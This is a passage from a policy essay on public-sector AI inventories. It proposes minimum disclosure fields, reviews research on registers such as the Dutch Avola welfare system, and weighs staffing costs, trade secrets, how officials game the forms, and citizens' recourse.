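|---|---|---|---|
| **Identifier** (a permanent code) | Whoever runs the inventory | Look up last year's codes and see what happened to each system | Everyone |
| **Owner** | The office that uses the system | Ask the named official to pause it | Office name for everyone; a phone number for the regulator |
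| **Model** (class, base model, version and host) | The seller or the developer | Compare the answer with logs of which model the software calls | Everyone, unless the system is classified |
| **Autonomy** (what a person must approve) | The office | Count the share of last month's actions that a person approved | Everyone |
| **Access** (what the system can change) | The office's IT team | Try something the system shouldn't be able to do | Broad categories for everyone; details for the regulator |
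| **Changes** (how often, and date of the last one) | The seller for the model; the office for its instructions and tools | Compare the supplier's notices with monthly results on the same test files | Everyone |
| **Date of the entry** | The official who fills in the form | Use an automatic timestamp | Everyone |
| **Incident link** | The office, the seller and whoever handles complaints | Search complaints and incident reports for the identifier | A count and summary for everyone; details for the regulator |

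No one person knows all the answers, so a form sent to a single official will probably be incomplete. The seller could send its answers to every customer, ideally copied from an AI bill of materials, and the IT team could supply the access details. The office would then have to answer only the questions about its own use.

Das and Guha suggest that registers share a smaller core of fields, such as a system ID, the organisation, the stage of development and the date of the last update. Separate modules would cover subjects such as human involvement and risk. This would make registers much easier to compare. But if the modules were optional, whole agencies might skip them, and the regulator needs to know about autonomy in every case.

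Das and colleagues recommend labeling empty answers to distinguish a blank from a pending update, a requirement that has ended, an answer withheld by law, and a question that doesn't apply. They also recommend keeping old answers visible. After the surname fault, for example, the regulator could add one incident code to all 42 entries, and an office considering the same product two years later could still find the code.

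Somebody has to check the entries. GAO recommended that the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, set up quality assurance for its inventory entries and make clear to staff that the list must include all AI uses, and the agency agreed. Outsiders can also look for omissions. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) proposes examining public documents for signs that a language model helped to write them, which could expose an agency that uses a chatbot heavily but hasn't listed one. The paper describes inventories and purchasing records as more reliable and detailed than this method.

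### Getting more from existing records

Governments could connect their inventories to other records they already have. According to Das and colleagues, Emma Lurie and four colleagues (2026) tried to match the American inventory with two older kinds of disclosure in *Triangulating Across US Federal AI Transparency Regimes*. Agencies publish system-of-records notices about their databases of personal information and file information collection requests when they want to gather information from the public.

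For the benefits office, a notice might show whose records are in the database the agent reads, and a request might include the form on which claimants report their income. The regulator could use both to work out whom the surname fault might have harmed. But these documents are about data, so they probably wouldn't show which model was running or whether a clerk approved its changes.

Lurie and colleagues found it hard to follow systems across the three sources because there were no persistent identifiers, the level of detail varied, and agencies updated the inventory only once a year. A shared code would solve only part of this, because one notice may cover a database that a dozen AI systems use, and one AI system may use a dozen databases. Even perfect matching wouldn't produce a single row for each system.

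De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, instead studied one entry in a Dutch city's register in depth. The entry describes Avola, a program that applies welfare law to an applicant's details and advises a caseworker on whether they are eligible. Avola follows rules that people wrote, so the American inventory would leave it out.

The researchers mapped Avola and the people and organisations that control it, using mainly the register entry. In two three-hour workshops, six people added what was missing. Two worked for the city, two for civil-society groups, and two for the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between residents and the city. The researchers also interviewed two other city employees. They then applied a safety-engineering method that starts with a loss, such as a wrongly refused benefit, and looks for ways the safeguards against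 it could fail.

They found several that the entry alone would not have revealed. An applicant's details might be out of date in a government database. The caseworker might trust Avola anyway, believing that it simply applies the law, or might hesitate to disagree because quality-assurance staff check whether departures from its advice are justified. Any complaint from the applicant would go back to the caseworker responsible for the case.

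The entry mentioned the city's assessments of Avola's effects on privacy and fundamental rights but gave no results. Participants from the civil-society groups asked whether those assessments still applied to the version in use. A date of last change would help answer that question. The city let the researchers read the rights assessment. When asked about error measures, the city said that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

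These failures could happen, but the researchers found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights. A study with eight participants and one system can't show how common such weaknesses are. The method is far too slow for thousands of entries, though it may be worth the effort for a system that decides who gets welfare. Better fields would have answered some of the participants' questions in advance, but none of the four would have revealed the weakness in the complaints process.

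### The cost in staff time

If gathering and writing the answers for one minimum record takes six hours, which is a guess, the 3,611 entries in the American inventory would take about 21,700 hours, or roughly 12 people working for a year. Four half-hour updates per entry would take another four people. Even if each record took three times as long, the expense would be small for a government of that size. Banks have kept detailed model inventories for years, so the work is feasible for an organisation with enough money at stake.

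The burden is heavier for a small office. De Troya and colleagues think the Dutch city's thin answers probably reflected a lack of expertise or resources, and they warn against dismissing such efforts as insincere. A longer form might only produce more thin answers from an office like that. OMB was trying to reduce this kind of work when it moved common commercial tools to a separate form.

For every system, governments could first ask only whether it can change anything outside itself and whether its output affects decisions about people, and require the full record if either answer is yes. Vendors could also do more of the work. In the invented sector, ten vendors could describe their ten products once, so that 100 offices would not each have to research the same facts. With these changes, the objection would mostly no longer apply to large agencies, but it would still apply to small ones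 unless somebody pays for help.

### Trade secrets and free speech

A company whose product is mostly somebody else's model has a commercial reason to hide the model's name, because customers might go straight to the developer. But the name is hardly a trade secret that deserves protection from the people who rely on the product. The autonomy and access fields mostly describe how the office set up the system, which isn't the company's secret.

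Disputes over trade secrets are more serious when the disclosure concerns training. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would require developers of the largest models to publish information about how they train them. The minimum record includes no information about training.

Private companies may have a better legal argument against disclosure. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that state laws that force AI companies to disclose information may violate the right to free speech, with California as an early test case. A public agency can describe its own systems without raising this problem and can make disclosure a condition of a contract, so the trade-secret objection is weak for government systems. A law that forced private hospitals to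 publish the same facts might end up in court, where the constitutional question is still open.

The security objection to publishing details of access is stronger, so the table reserves some answers for the regulator. But governments can abuse the power to withhold answers. New York lets the state redact details from its public inventory, according to Route Fifty's *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026), and the lawmaker who introduced the law says the governor watered down its transparency provisions. Any government with this power should have to publish how many answers it has withheld.

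### Gaming the form

Officials will learn which answers bring extra work. American agencies have already moved systems out of the high-impact category without giving reasons, and California's first survey found no high-risk systems. A CalMatters commentary (2026) concludes from the California case that regulating technology through transparency will not bring significant change or even let the public know what the government is doing.

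That is a fair criticism of a survey that let agencies decide what counted as "high-risk". The four fields leave less room for interpretation, because a technician can test whether a system can change a payment. Random checks would also help. If an auditor examined a random tenth of all entries each year, an office with five false entries would have about a 41% chance each year of having at least one examined.

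The benefits office could still game its entries by splitting its agent into two programs, one that only decides on changes and another that only carries them out. Each program's entry would look reassuring. The office could also have a clerk approve everything without reading it, and even a figure from the logs would show only that a person had clicked. The objection about gaming therefore applies much more to autonomy than to access.

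### Openness without recourse

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) identifies three common failures in rules on disclosing AI training data, and they apply to inventories too. The required facts may not serve the stated goal, the requirement may go unenforced, or the disclosure may not change what developers do. Better fields address the first failure and audits address the second, but even if every entry were complete and true, nobody would be obliged to act on it.

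*Dutch Comfort* (Cath and Jansen, 2021) examines the limits of city registers. Das and colleagues cite it for the warning that registers can strip AI systems of their context and politics, even when people have already documented the harm such systems do in welfare. A register can then make a city look open without giving claimants a better way to challenge a decision. One of the ombudsman's staff in the Avola study similarly complained that the register gives "the illusion of explanatory power".

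Nieuwenhuizen's view is more mixed. She finds that registers make civil servants more disciplined, even though watchdogs get little from them. This fits her phrase "meaningful box-ticking exercise", which De Troya and colleagues quote. The benefit depends on officials acting on what they find.

The minimum record could support recourse. If the benefits office knew when the faulty version was running and kept a log of what its agent changed, it could find the claimants whose files contained two people with the same surname, recheck their payments and repay them without waiting for complaints. Most people with a wrong payment will never suspect a language model, so this could help many more of them than an appeals process alone.

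But someone must be required to do it. Sanders and Schneier point to a 2016 French law that requires the government to notify people when it has automated a decision about them and lets them appeal to a human reviewer. Such a notice could include the system's identifier, so that a claimant's lawyer could look up what the system was able to change and whether anyone had approved the change.

The recourse objection applies fully where people have no right to appeal. The American inventory reported that the law did not allow appeals against Hurricane Score, a tool that rated people in immigration cases, and a more detailed entry would not have given those people a right to appeal.
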